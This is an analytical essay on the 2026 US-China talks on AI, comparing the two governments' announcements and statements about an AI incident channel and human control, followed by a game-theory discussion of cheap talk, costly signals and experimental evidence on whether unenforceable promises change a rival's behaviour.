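It is hard to know how much weight to give Xi's call for safeguards. He risked little by making it, because Trump had already said he did not want any changes. Limits on the most advanced models would also affect American companies more if, as Bessent claims, they are ahead. But Xi had used similar language in July, before the US had made any offer, to an audience mainly from China and developing countries, so he was not just trying to make Trump look bad.

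The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, Washington time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. The State Council, China's cabinet, carried the same paragraph on AI as the ministry. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' paragraphs, which differ as follows.

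| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
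| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The paragraphs are otherwise so similar that officials must have agreed on the text beforehand. After Geneva, by contrast, the two governments had published different agendas and complaints. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests that both governments counted the New York talks as the first. Neither text contains a complaint about AI, a reference to chips in its AI paragraph, or a commitment to limit, test or disclose anything.

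The White House described the dialogue as already existing, while in the Chinese text it has yet to be set up. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House similarly said the new Board of Trade had begun operating that week. But China's Commerce Ministry dates the board's first meeting to 13 November, seven weeks later. An American announcement that something has been established may therefore mean only that both governments have agreed to it.

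### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

The most visible difference is the name used for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun saying "super intelligence", or SI, including at the United Nations that week. Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and does not mention any such agreement.

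Beijing's list did not contradict the White House. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua's later account of the Shenzhen meeting, tactfully attributes the term "artificial intelligence" to Xi and "super intelligence" to Trump.

The change of name could mislead people who follow the subject. The administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI of any kind, but the word usually means machines cleverer than people, which many researchers consider a separate and much greater danger than today's systems. When Trump says that he and Xi discussed SI, they may have discussed losing control of such machines, or they may have discussed chatbots. The name "SI Dialogue" is therefore not evidence that the governments have agreed to discuss the greater danger.

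Beijing also had a reason to avoid the term "super intelligence", since joining a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could seem to confirm the American suspicion that China is secretly racing to build it.

China's list shows that AI played a small part in the summit. AI is the seventh of its eight items, after cooperation against drugs and before the lease of two giant pandas to the zoo in Atlanta. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could prove as useful as the paragraph on AI if an AI malfunction ever looks like an attack.

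### From the summit to Bessent's speech

The two governments spoke very differently about the new dialogue in the following days. On 28 September, Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). The next day, four days after the White House had announced the dialogue, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

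Trump's remark does not strictly contradict the fact sheet, which promises only an exchange of views. But Chinese officials had to decide whether Bessent, who had negotiated the text, spoke for the president. American negotiators can offer little if the other side expects the president to disown what they agree to.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this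 technology". He also said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

This programme was broader than the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent had described in May. It covered testing before release, which concerns what the two countries' own companies build, and misunderstanding between the two systems, which concerns what the governments might do to each other. Bessent had moved closer to the subjects that American officials had wanted to discuss in Geneva.

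The two governments could also learn about each other by exchanging testing methods. A laboratory that explains how it tests whether a model can help with biological weapons shows how seriously it takes the danger and what it would count as a warning sign, without having to hand over the model or the test results. Chinese experts might accept this more readily than joint testing, since Cai Cuihong objected to risk assessments that the United States defines alone.

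However, the September texts do not mention testing. Bessent said only that "we also expect" the exchange, and no Chinese official is on record promising it. His speech is better evidence of what the Treasury wanted from the talks than of what the two governments had agreed to do.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

The third meeting took place during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which China hosted. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) described it beforehand as a high-stakes meeting amid tensions over AI. The US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on AI chips on 16 November, and the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading American maker of those chips, had resigned abruptly over a scandal.

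The leaders nevertheless made a show of friendship. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Their meeting lasted an hour and also had to cover trade, farm goods, Taiwan and Iran, so they cannot have said much about AI.

According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump, by contrast, called for closer cooperation "in areas such as farm products, energy and super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but Xinhua does not say whether AI will be part of it.

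Most of the detail on the American side comes from television interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had both shown a strong interest in SI and thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. He told Fox News the same day that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to a Reuters report relayed in News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

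Before he met Xi, Trump had told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said its harmful aspects needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) both presented the day as a contrast between the two presidents.

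Most of Trump's statements can be reconciled, since he could reject rules made by an international body and still accept a few limits he had negotiated directly with China. He also said that he would not veto reasonable AI safeguards passed by Congress, but objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. This suggests that he objects mainly to the cost to American companies. His statement in Shenzhen is harder to reconcile with his remark of 29 September, when he rejected working with Xi in particular.

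Trump may have changed his mind, or he may have been describing a pleasant conversation generously. The Republicans lost the midterm elections between the two statements, and he now faced questions about working with the Democrats on AI rules. It is unclear whether this affected what he said about China.

"Minimum guardrails" is too vague to count as a commitment. The phrase could refer to a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, to testing before release, or to safeguards that companies already apply. The leaders named no officials to define it and set no deadline. The Chinese account does not show that Xi used the phrase or agreed to it.

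### Bessent's claim about military AI

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

If the presidents did agree on this, they went well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But in describing the agreement, Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally of launching a "major military operation". A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target, while a rule about launching major operations would allow such a drone as long as a person had ordered the attack in which it took part.

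Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement. The closest it comes is Xi's remark on human control, which is about AI in general. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons. An American official citing the Shenzhen agreement would have to rely on Bessent's memory of it.

Chinese officials may have left the agreement out because they thought it only restated what Xi had already said. They may also have agreed to less than Bessent thought. Each government could believe its own version, and they might discover the difference only when one accused the other of breaking the promise. A short joint text would have removed the problem, and the September paragraph shows that the two sides were able to write one.

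### The exchange due in November

Both governments said in September that the next exchange in the SI Dialogue would take place by or in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the exchange as due. There appears to be no public report that it took place.

The two governments may still have met their deadline. Officials may have talked privately during the APEC summit, which Bessent attended, or the governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. But both governments would have had good reason to announce a successful meeting. There is clearer public evidence of progress on other parts of the September package. The Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry then announced that a working group on agriculture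 would hold its first meeting soon.

If the exchange did not take place, outsiders would learn more from that than from most of the statements made in 2026. It was one of the few promises about AI from the two governments that outsiders could check, because it had a date.

### American and Chinese negotiating postures

Bessent presented the United States throughout the year as the stronger side. In May he said the country could hold talks because it was in the lead. In November he said American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. He also thought China was probably "many years behind" in chips.

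Whatever its use at home, this posture has worked less well as a message to China. The commentators quoted by Asia Times took Washington's request for talks as a sign that the Americans were afraid of losing. They may have believed this or just found it useful to say. Either way, telling a rival that one is ahead does little to convince it when it can read the same benchmark results and has its own reasons to disagree.

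The posture also makes it harder to propose restraint. A government that describes its lead as its main protection will find it awkward to suggest that both sides slow down, and its rival has reason to suspect any proposal that would preserve that lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition and that competition would not affect it. This is plausible for a narrow rule that applies equally to both armed forces, but less so for limits on how companies develop their models, where the competition is most intense.

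#### A delegation led by the Treasury

At the Geneva talks, technology officials had led the American delegation and a diplomat had led the Chinese one. In 2026 the United States chose Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead, and his Chinese counterpart was a vice-premier responsible for the economy.

This arrangement has practical advantages. Bessent and He already met regularly, so neither government had to create a new forum or argue over who should attend. Both were senior enough to speak to their presidents directly, whereas the officials who met in Geneva were much more junior and never held a second round. The Treasury also has a direct interest in preventing one of the shared dangers, AI-assisted attacks on banks.

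But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions. By putting AI in the same talks as tariffs, the two governments made it easier for China to ask for chips in return for safety measures, which Washington says it will not discuss. A dispute over soybeans could also delay talks about dangerous models. AI would also have to wait if the two sides started with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. In Shenzhen, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that they might prefer to do this.

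It is also unclear who would supply the technical knowledge. Bessent can negotiate an alert channel, but exchanging methods for testing advanced models requires people who run those tests, and the September texts do not name the agencies that will take part. The list of participants at a second exchange would show whether the two governments intend to discuss the technology in detail.

#### The chip rule of 16 November

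American restrictions limit the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have long been able to rent time on the same chips in data centres in other countries and use them over the internet. The Commerce Department's new rule targets this practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

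Bessent said the next day that remote access "has been curtailed". Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced one that Chinese buyers could get with a licence. He said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply.

One explanation for the timing is that Washington wanted to show, just before the leaders met, that it would not relax its controls in return for cooperation on safety. If so, the rule was a more convincing message than a speech, because American chipmakers and data centres stood to lose business from it. Another explanation is that the administration was under pressure at home to look firm after the scandal at Nvidia. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had voiced different views on chip restrictions in its wake. These explanations could both be true, and Chinese officials could not easily tell whether the rule was aimed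 mainly at them or at Congress.

Beijing responded mildly. Xi did not cancel the meeting, and he went to the airport to greet Trump two days after the rule appeared. Xinhua reported that he asked both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade, but its report did not mention chips or export controls. At Woodside and in Geneva, by contrast, the Chinese side had openly protested against the controls.

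This may mean Beijing has accepted that it cannot use AI talks to get the controls lifted. It may also have decided not to appear dependent on American chips when its companies are ordering few of them. Or Xi may have complained in private while state media kept the published account friendly. Bessent's remark that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips gives some support to this last reading.

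### What had changed by November

In May there was little public sign of the new AI talks beyond one interview and one spokesman's answer. By November the two governments had published almost identical paragraphs about them, and officials had met at least once. Xi had twice asked Trump in person to help keep AI under human control, and Chinese state media had reported the request after the Shenzhen meeting. The talks had also continued despite a new American chip restriction that Beijing could have used as an excuse to end them. The value of these developments is still open to doubt.

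The best argument for scepticism is that Biden and Xi's talks followed a similar course and then stopped. Biden and Xi agreed to talk, their officials met once, and the two leaders made a statement about human control of weapons. Trump and Xi took the same three steps between May and November 2026, about twice as fast, but with a weaker written record of the final statement.

The outcome could be different this time for two reasons. A change of president did much to end the earlier talks, whereas Trump and Xi both remain in office and have kept meeting. The incident channel is also new, and if the governments build it, some officials on each side will have to deal with AI incidents as part of their job, whatever the presidents are saying. But Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would count, and two months later the governments had still not said.

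The meetings had also done little to clarify either government's position to the other. US officials had heard Xi ask for human control but did not know what he would accept to achieve it. Chinese officials had heard Trump reject guardrails, reject working with Xi and then welcome guardrails, all within ten weeks. In working out the American position, they would probably have given more weight to the chip rule than to these statements, because the rule was written down. No American or Chinese company had to test, delay or disclose a model because of anything the two presidents agreed.

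Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. On 5 December, *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026), a report on the Russian news site Life.ru, quoted Trump telling Fox News that he expected Xi to come. The two sides had tariff cuts to complete, and their trade truce was to expire on 10 January 2027. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

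## How talk without commitments can change what a rival does

Nothing that Trump and Xi said about AI in 2026 obliged either government to do anything. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can enforce or check them. A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere government would lose too much by imitating. Cheap talk can change a rival's behaviour when the two sides' interests partly overlap, although much of the theory of bargaining between states implies that a rival should ignore it and watch for costly signals. Experiments give some idea of how much cheap talk changes behaviour.

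### Why rivals miss agreements that both would prefer

Both sides lose something in a war, so two states would do better to agree on the eventual settlement without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to do so. In one example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and they can agree on any division that gives both more than that. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

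Fearon argues that fully rational leaders can disagree in this way only if each knows something that the other does not. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but the incentive to misstate it stops them. A government that exaggerates its strength or determination may win concessions, and one that reveals its real plans may become easier to attack. Each side knows that the other has these incentives.

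He tests whether talking would help by adding an announcement to a simple model. State A decides how much to take from state B without knowing how much B would tolerate before going to war. Before A decides, B can announce which interests it would fight for. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, A will generally take the same amount whatever B says. A learns nothing from the announcement because it knows B would say anything that led A to take less, whether or not it was true.

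Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but German leaders knew that Russia had reason to give it whether or not it was true. Three days earlier their own foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

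Governments bargaining over AI have incentives similar to those of governments bargaining over war. A government might offer to limit its most advanced models, even if it would never do so, hoping that its rival would slow down first.

Better information would not remove the second obstacle Fearon describes, the commitment problem, in which both sides know what they want but at least one would have reason to break an agreement later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both ideas to the period before one state develops superintelligence and describes commitment problems as the greater danger. If that is right, leaders could fully understand each other and still be unable to make a deal.

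Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, so chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in war. A quiet year or a crisis after a summit is therefore weak evidence of whether the summit worked.

### When cheap talk is informative

In Fearon's model, B always wants A to take less, so its interests conflict with A's on the point it is talking about. Interests do not always conflict in this way. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe an employer filling a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant who knows her own ability. If a less able applicant would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and everyone wants it, all applicants will claim high ability, and the employer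 learns nothing from what they say.

A statement that commits the speaker to nothing is more credible if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. Farrell and Rabin call such a statement *self-signalling*. A warning that criminals have stolen a powerful model comes fairly close, since a government would usually gain little by inventing the theft. A promise to slow down if the other side does so is not self-signalling, because a government that planned to race would also want its rival to believe it.

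A speaker with the same interests as the listener can reveal everything, and one with directly opposed interests can reveal nothing useful, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. Most diplomatic statements fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in such cases the speaker in effect divides the range of possible truths into parts and reports only which part the truth lies in.

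Suppose, for example, that a government's concern about AI can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and that it always wants its rival to think the level is 10 points higher than it is. The rival cannot believe an exact figure, because the government would add 10 to it. But it can believe a government that says only "low", meaning 0 to 30, or "high", meaning 30 to 100. It will then estimate the level at 15 or 65, the middle of the range. A government at 20 would like its rival to believe 30. Saying "low" makes the rival's estimate 15 points too low, and saying "high" makes it 35 points too high, so the government tells the truth. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the rival could not believe even "low" or "high".

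This is a reason to judge the bland wording of many readouts a little less harshly. When two governments say only that AI carries serious risks, that may be as much as either could believe from the other. They may also have had nothing more to say, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone.

A listener can also ignore everything the speaker says. Game theorists call this a *babbling* outcome. If nobody listens, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, so the listener is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language rarely behave like this, and that they usually start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. Still, a government that often changes its position, as Trump did on AI guardrails, can lead others to stop listening.

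Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found evidence that cheap talk can convey information in a real market. They studied millions of online negotiations and argue that some sellers use round prices to show that they would accept less for a quick sale. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. A patient seller could also list at a round number, but has a reason not to because it would attract lower offers.

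Governments may face the same trade-off when they decide how eager to appear. A government that plainly wants an AI agreement is more likely to get one, but also more likely to get poor terms.

### Two governments deciding whether to restrain AI development

The following example shows how a statement might change a decision. Two governments each choose whether to restrain their development of the most dangerous AI systems or race. A "sincere" government most prefers mutual restraint, and an "insincere" one most prefers to race while its rival shows restraint. The numbers represent how much each government values each outcome.

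| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere government restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Sincere government races | 3 | 1 |
| Insincere government restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Insincere government races | 5 | 1 |

An insincere government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A sincere government's best choice depends on the probability *p* that it expects its rival to show restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is above one half.

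Suppose the sincere government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is also sincere, and assume for now that a sincere rival will restrain. The government decides to race, although both might have preferred restraint. Then the two leaders meet, and the rival says it wants both countries to hold back. In this example, sincere governments say this 90 per cent of the time and insincere ones 40 per cent of the time.

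Out of 100 possible rivals, 40 are sincere, and 36 of these make the statement. The other 60 are insincere, and 24 of these make it. So 36 of the 60 rivals that make the statement are sincere, and hearing it raises the probability that the rival is sincere from 40 to 60 per cent. This is above one half, so the listener now restrains itself. If the rival had said nothing, the probability would have fallen to 10 per cent, because only 4 of the 40 silent rivals are sincere.

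At 60 per cent, restraint is worth only slightly more on average than racing, 2.4 compared with 2.2. In four cases out of ten, the listener restrains alone and gets 0, when it would have got 1 by racing. The statement changes the decision only if the listener begins with a probability between about 31 and 50 per cent. Below that range it would race anyway, and above it, it would already have decided to restrain. Repeating the statement would add little, since an insincere government that was willing to say it once would probably say it again.

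The weakest assumption is that only 40 per cent of insincere governments make the statement. Like the applicants who all claim high ability, these governments gain if they are believed and lose nothing by speaking. If they all made the statement, the probability that a government making it was sincere would be 37.5 per cent, and the listener would continue to race. The statement changes the listener's choice only if fewer than 60 per cent of insincere governments make it.

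Some insincere governments may have reasons not to make a promise. It can annoy supporters at home, encourage officials who favour restraint, or embarrass the government when others quote it later. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes lying without consequences and verifiable disclosure as two extremes, with many cases between them. Governments do decline to make statements that appear to have no consequences, as China did on nuclear launch decisions before the Lima meeting. But sincere governments may also stay silent for fear of looking weak, and the more often they do, the less a statement reveals about whether a government is sincere.

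### What a costly signal must cost

If words are not enough, a sincere government can try to prove its intentions with an act that requires sacrifice. The act must require a larger sacrifice from an insincere government than from a sincere one, because an insincere government gains more from being trusted. If its rival believes it and holds back, an insincere government races alone and gets 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4. A sincere government gets 4 instead of 1, a gain of 3.

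A signal therefore cannot show that a government is sincere if sincere and insincere governments would lose the same amount by sending it. If the loss is 2, both will send it, and if it is 5, neither will. If it is 3.5, only the insincere government will send it, and the rival would be right to trust that government less for doing so. For the signal to work, a sincere government must lose less than 3 by sending it, and an insincere one must lose more than 4.

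A government that says it is holding back on AI might make that claim more credible by letting foreign experts inspect its data centres. If the claim were true, the government would lose some secrecy, but if it had a hidden programme, it would lose the advantage that programme gave it. Even a sincere government might have too much to lose to agree, though, because the inspectors might also learn about its military systems or its companies' methods.

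A leader can also put their reputation at stake. Fearon mentions the political damage a leader suffers at home if an announcement proves false. The risk of this damage is useful because only a leader who breaks the promise faces it, but it depends on someone finding out. If exposure would set an insincere government back by 10 on the scale used here, the promise deters it only if the chance of exposure is above 40 per cent. Outsiders could easily miss a secret training run, so promises about AI are weaker signals than promises about things that a satellite can photograph.

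A costly signal can also send the wrong message. Fearon's examples include building weapons and mobilising troops, which show that a state is willing to fight, and he warns that such signals may increase the risk of war. A government that built enormous data centres to show that it could not lose an AI race would also speed up the race. The American chip rule of November 2026, also a costly signal, showed firmness but gave no sign of what Washington would accept in return for restraint.

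### Five ways in which a meeting may matter

A meeting can do more than change what one government thinks of another's promises. It may let each side learn the other's concerns, change how each expects the other to behave, create *common knowledge* (something each side knows, knows the other knows, and so on), give officials permission to act, or set terms and create bodies for later talks. A government can benefit from several of these effects without trusting its rival.

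#### Learning the other side's concerns

Governments can learn most from talks on subjects where neither gains by misleading the other. Both would probably be harmed if terrorists used AI in an attack, or if either government mistook an accident for an act of war, so each has reason to describe these dangers accurately. Their statements about their own plans or technical lead are less reliable.

Even a sincere government may hide a concern because it does not know whether its rival shares it. Farrell and Rabin point out that a mediator could help by asking each side privately and revealing an answer only if the other side had given a matching one. Two presidents cannot easily do this face to face. Experts in Track II dialogue may come closer, since they can raise a concern without committing their governments to it. However, their governments may have told them very little.

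#### Changing expected behaviour

An unenforceable statement can still make restraint look safer. This works best when both sides already prefer mutual restraint and the main obstacle is doubt about each other. Farrell and Rabin call a promise *self-committing* if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. A sincere government's promise of restraint is self-committing because, if the listener believed it, the government would get 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. An insincere government's promise is not, because that government would get 5 by breaking it and only 4 by keeping it.

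The same mechanism can do harm. A meeting that goes badly may lower expectations, as silence did in the example, while one that goes too well may lead a government to hold back when its rival does not intend to.

#### Creating common knowledge

The example treated a sincere rival's restraint as certain, but such a rival has doubts of its own and will hold back only if it expects the same in return. For the chance of restraint to reach one half, a listener who thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to be sincere must therefore be at least 83 per cent sure that a sincere rival will trust it (0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5). A private assurance from one side may not create that confidence. If both leaders make the same statement in public, each side knows that the other has heard its statement.

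A little experimental evidence suggests that this matters. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) describes a study by Cachon and Camerer of a game in which groups did best if most members chose a high number. The experimenters changed the payoffs so that players would lose money unless the group settled on a high choice. Groups moved towards better outcomes when the change was common knowledge, but the typical choice stayed the same when players learned of it only privately.

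A jointly worded text is a simple way to create common knowledge. The two governments' matching paragraphs of September 2026 come close to this, but only the American side has spoken of "minimum guardrails". However, leaders may be less frank about their fears if they expect them to appear in the other side's public readout.

#### Giving officials permission to act

Fearon deliberately treats each state as a single decision-maker. Real governments consist of many people, some of whom may want to work with the other side but fear looking disloyal. A regulator who discusses dangerous AI capabilities with a rival's officials, for example, may face that suspicion. If the leader has publicly approved the talks, the regulator can point to that approval, and colleagues who object must explain why they are obstructing the leader.

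Permission requires the leader to be consistent, but it does not require the two governments to trust each other. After Trump's remark of 29 September about not working with Xi, an American official could reasonably have waited to see whether Trump still supported the dialogue. Permission also achieves little if nobody has named the officials or given them a task.

#### Setting terms and bodies for later talks

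Two sides that want to cooperate can still disagree about how. Farrell and Rabin discuss a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces a different plan, they are no closer to a decision. Washington and Beijing were in a similar position when they announced different agendas for Geneva.

Farrell and Rabin cite a proof by Rabin that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect to do at least as well as under the other's favourite arrangement. If Washington and Beijing would each rather talk in the other's preferred setting than not talk at all, arguing over the setting should not lose them all the benefit of talking. Farrell and Rabin also note that a fixed convention can work better than talking when it is unclear who should decide. A standing body with a regular chair, an agenda and agreed definitions can provide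 such a convention.

Theories of cheap talk usually assume that both sides understand the words, which is doubtful for terms such as "loss of control". A glossary or a working group can help them agree on definitions without requiring either side to give anything up. But a working group is easy to set up and may not keep meeting, as happened with the Geneva dialogue, which never held a second round.

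### Experiments on promises

Economists have tested cheap talk by paying people to play games in which both players do best if they cooperate, but each has a safer choice. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared games with no messages, messages from one player, and messages from both. In one game, the safe choice earned 800 points whatever the other player did. The cooperative choice earned 1,000 points if both players made it and nothing otherwise, so its expected score was higher only if a player was more than 80 per cent sure that the other would cooperate.

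Honesty was fairly easy in that game because a player who chose the safe option earned 800 whatever the other player did, and so had no reason to mislead. But a sincere government that races gets 3 if its rival restrains and 1 if it does not, so it wants its rival to restrain whatever it plans to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate is uninformative in such a situation. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this argument but suspected that talking would still help a good deal.

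Charness tested the question with 252 people, nearly all of them students, at a university in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with anonymous partners who changed each round. One player in each pair first wrote down an intended move, and then both chose. In some sessions nobody could send a message, and in others the players faced a prisoner's dilemma, where a player always does better by betraying the other, as the insincere government does by racing. Charness also reports an experiment by Clark and colleagues (1997), in which both players sent messages in the kind of game Aumann had in mind.

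| Game | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choice earns a fixed amount (Cooper's game) | Both cooperated in 0% of cases | 53% with one message, 90% with two |
| Each player always wants the other to cooperate (Charness's game) | Both cooperated in 13% to 21% of cases | 86% with one message |
| The same kind of game (Clark's version) | 19% of choices were cooperative | 42% of choices with two messages |
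| Prisoner's dilemma (Charness's version) | Not tested | 10% of choices with one message |

The figures for Cooper's game cover the last 11 of 22 rounds. In all three games where players shared an interest in cooperating, they cooperated more often when they could talk, which is evidence against the strict version of Aumann's argument. But the size of the effect varied greatly. In Clark's version, 81 per cent of messages promised cooperation, but in most cases players did not cooperate.

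The prisoner's dilemma results suggest that promises are unreliable when the speaker has no reason to keep them. According to Charness, 79 per cent of the messages promised cooperation, but only 12 per cent of the players who made that promise kept it. Most of their partners did not believe them. Players seem to have considered the incentives behind a promise as well as its wording.

Charness found that timing also mattered. When players had to choose before writing their message, the results were much closer to those without messages. Talking may therefore help more while a government is still deciding. A leader who arrives with a settled policy and describes it favourably has much the same incentives as a player who has already chosen. A foreign government usually finds it hard to tell whether the other side's policy is already settled.

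### Leaders' impressions of each other

Supporters of summits often argue that leaders learn things in person that they could not learn from a written message. In *The Personal Touch*, Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) studied how Neville Chamberlain judged Germany's sincerity in the late 1930s and how Ronald Reagan judged Soviet intentions in the late 1980s. They concluded that leaders rely to an important extent on personal impressions and treat them as credible evidence, alongside costly signals. They also discuss the 1961 Vienna summit between Kennedy and Khrushchev, which left a negative impression.

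Yarhi-Milo later found that leaders often set aside their own experts' evaluations in favour of such "vivid" information, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. *Social bonding in diplomacy* records that Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo in 1987 how much the "human factor" had meant in his dealings with Reagan.

The impressions leaders use to judge each other can be wrong. Chamberlain's confidence in Hitler was disastrously mistaken, while Reagan's growing trust in Gorbachev proved largely justified. Hall and Yarhi-Milo chose their cases to show that their theory was plausible, so they cannot establish from those cases how often leaders judge correctly.

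Holmes (2013) goes further in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, arguing that the human brain has dedicated processes for reading other people's intentions in person, so leaders who meet can judge each other with more certainty than economic models predict. He draws on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person performs an action and when they see someone else perform it.

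Later research has weakened this explanation. *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions* (Thompson, Bird and Catmur, 2022) describes an experiment that used magnetic pulses to disrupt one of these regions while people watched hand movements. Some had to identify the action and others the intention behind it. The region helped people recognise what someone was doing but not why. Meeting in person may still teach leaders something useful, but the experiment makes mirror neurons a poor reason to believe that leaders can detect a rival's strategic aims, which are much harder to read than a hand movement.

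Research on lie detection is more discouraging. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. The participants were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies.

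These rates would make little difference to the government in the worked example. If it starts with a 40 per cent chance that its rival is sincere and its leader comes away thinking the rival told the truth, its estimate should rise only to about 43 per cent. If the leader thinks the rival lied, it should fall to about 36 per cent. But an overconfident leader, who wrongly believes he can judge sincerity correctly 80 per cent of the time, would raise the estimate to 73 per cent after judging the rival truthful, and would choose restraint on very weak evidence.

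People also look for the wrong signs of lying. Levine (2018) notes that people across cultures believe liars avoid eye contact. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent. A nervous official who is telling the truth may therefore seem less trustworthy than a polished one who is lying. Interpreters and prepared statements make lies even harder to detect.

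### How far the results apply to governments

Laboratory players normally know the rules and the payoffs. In Charness's experiment, they knew whether they were playing a game where cooperation could benefit both or a prisoner's dilemma, and they behaved very differently in the two. American and Chinese leaders do not know which kind of rival they face. The high rates of cooperation therefore suggest what talking might achieve once two governments have established that they share an interest, but they are much weaker evidence that talking can establish that interest.

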